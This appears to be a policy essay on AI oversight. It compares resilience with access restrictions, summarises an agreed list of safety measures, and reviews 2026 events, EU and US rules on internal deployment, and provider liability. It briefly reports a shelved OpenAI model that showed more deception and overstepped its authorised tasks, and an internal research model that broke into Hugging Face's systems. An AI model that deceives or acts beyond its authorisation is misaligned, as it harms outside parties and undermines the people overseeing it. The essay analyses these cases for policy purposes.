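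Advocates of resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, admit that it has a political weakness. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local governments to act together, and the American government is bad at that. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies.

Nonproliferation lengthens the oversight window, while resilience shortens the time needed to respond. If the window is four months and hospitals need eight to respond, doubling the window or halving their response time would barely be enough, so it makes sense to do some of both. Nonproliferation has more to offer against biological weapons, where defence may be harder and one successful attack could kill many people. For ordinary cybercrime, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience is stronger.

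Restricting access to a capability and building resilience both do little about an agent inside the company that built it. Restricting access leaves the capability with its first owner, and resilience assumes that society will still be able to recover. Supporters of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence accept that a halt would be expensive for industry, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be worse. The agreement would act before the window for oversight opens, which helps if that window might last only weeks, but it would require governments to act on less evidence.

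### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the authors of the "AI 2027" scenario, who belong to the AI Futures Project, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on several measures despite expecting very different futures:

- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
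- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should examine systems during training as well as at the end.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give independent safety researchers legal protection.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow AI's capabilities and its spread.
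- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and fund research on alignment without making it the only line of defence.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination.

They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

Most of these measures would help people notice problems sooner. Expertise in government would help officials decide faster. Keeping AI out of critical systems would allow more time to act, because a faulty system with little power takes longer to do irreversible damage. The list includes less about carrying out a response, and nothing about what a government should do in the week after it discovers a secret intelligence explosion.

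The remaining disagreement is about very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment will help manage the effects of deploying AI. "AI 2027" predicts that those controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

Some of the forecasts that Kapoor and Narayanan shared with the AI Futures Project were wrong within a year, including that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The AI Futures Project's timelines have since become much shorter. The measures that both camps support are more useful than the forecasts because they were meant to be sensible on any timeline. However, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their 2026 reply that the federal government had yet to take concrete action even on these measures.

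### Prescriptions, patches and a shelved model

Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

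This arrangement is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the state can correct it easily and mistakes with acne creams are mostly reversible. Common faults should also show up in the early stages. If one patient in 100 gets a clearly wrong prescription, the chance of at least one case is 63 per cent among the first 100 patients and 99 per cent among the first 500. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance among the first 500 is only 39 per cent. Review loosens with the number of patients rather than with time, so if the service became popular very quickly, it could pass 500 patients before slow side effects appeared. A similar scheme for more dangerous drugs would need longer stages.

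Defenders had much less time to repair PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reported that PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how word leaked early and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

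In this case the defenders found the flaws first, and one central repair could protect a large part of the web. Limiting access to a website also gave its owner time to install the repair. The outcome supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, though five days without a reported mass attack is a short time to judge by. A small organisation with nobody to install the repair would also have remained exposed.

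OpenAI found a problem in GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model before diffusion began, when no customers had it yet. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

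But it did so by its own standards, and cancelling a release doesn't alone prevent a company from using the model internally. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outside body that needed three months to review a model would have been studying GPT-6.1 Astra after its successor was on sale.

An incident in July showed that a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese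 business outlet Yicai.

In this case the model had no customers, the damage occurred outside the company, and a regulator due to gain new powers learned of the break-in when everyone else did. The break-in also served as a warning, because society could recover from it. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that after several such incidents the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI.

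### Which stage do the rules reach?

The EU's rules are strongest when a model is released. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was quick for an office with only 36 staff to evaluate models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

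*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an "open question" whether the Act covers internal deployment. Article 2(1) covers providers that put a system into service and, in some cases, systems whose output is used in the EU. Both provisions could apply to a company that uses its own model. But Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. It is hard to argue that a model that writes code for a company's commercial products is used solely for research, but one that only helps to design its successor might be exempt. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act just because they never release it.

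The uncertainty matters because internal use can last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in 2023. California's SB 53 is clearer, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their most advanced models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also applies before a model is released. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems. But the accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding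 and said that AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. If an auditor examines a company once a year, an average of six months will pass between a fault appearing at a random time and the auditor looking for it. That delay is acceptable for a risk that builds up over a decade but too long for one that develops in six weeks, so continuous monitoring by the internal team will matter more.

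Rules on how other organisations use AI are further behind. The EU has postponed its requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had reportedly done so by March 2026. Slow diffusion makes these delays less harmful.

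Wang and colleagues think regulators should focus on uses in any case. Rules for a whole model can rely only on features that all its uses share, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor predictors of whether it will treat job applicants fairly or make up legal cases. General-purpose models are also hard to evaluate. Testers can check a tool for predicting loan defaults against known outcomes, but they have no such standard for a model that might write children's stories or debug software.

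The argument that slow diffusion gives oversight time to act is persuasive for harms that arise from particular uses, and it follows from AI being general-purpose. It doesn't work for an agent that causes harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Regulators then have no outside use to regulate and have to look at the developer. A government worried about both kinds of harm needs rules for both developers and outside use.

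### When does being general-purpose excuse a provider?

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can influence a company before any regulator notices a problem. Companies often try to avoid liability by saying that their product is general-purpose. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find this excuse intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's good uses should cancel responsibility for its harmful ones. They argue that the excuse is persuasive in some circumstances but not others, and identify six factors that explain the difference.

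One defence of the excuse is that the provider is badly placed to prevent the harm. In Marginal Revolution's *AI and economic liability* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen imagines a bank robbery that criminals organise by email. Nobody would hold the email company responsible, since it has no control over the robbery and is not the "lowest-cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a bank could prevent a $100,000 fraud by spending $5,000 on checks, while an email company would have to spend $500,000 reading everyone's messages. Making the email company pay would be wasteful. But if an AI provider could block the same fraud for $1,000, the same reasoning would favour holding the provider responsible.

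Another defence is that no provider can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm without ruining it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who warns that if the creators of such tools were liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build them. Howard would regulate high-risk applications instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that American law already strongly protects telephone companies and other basic infrastructure providers when their users commit fraud.

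These are good reasons not to make providers pay for every misuse, but they don't justify complete immunity. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict. They hold developers morally responsible for "reasonably foreseeable" uses, whatever the developers intended. They suggest that developers test a system's capabilities from several perspectives, watermark their models, and monitor and report military uses. A provider that has taken these steps has a better excuse than one that never examined what its model could do.

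The comparison with telephones also becomes weaker as AI systems become more agentic. A telephone company only carries a fraudster's words, but an agent may run the whole fraud. The law and policy site Just Security points out that criminal law traditionally holds a technology's operator responsible, and that this approach is harder to apply to agents that plan and act for themselves because their actions can diverge from what anybody asked for. A provider can often see and stop those actions if it runs the agent on its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download, although publishing it was the provider's choice.

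When a company's own agent breaks into another company's systems, the company can't blame a customer's misuse, because it is both the agent's provider and its user.
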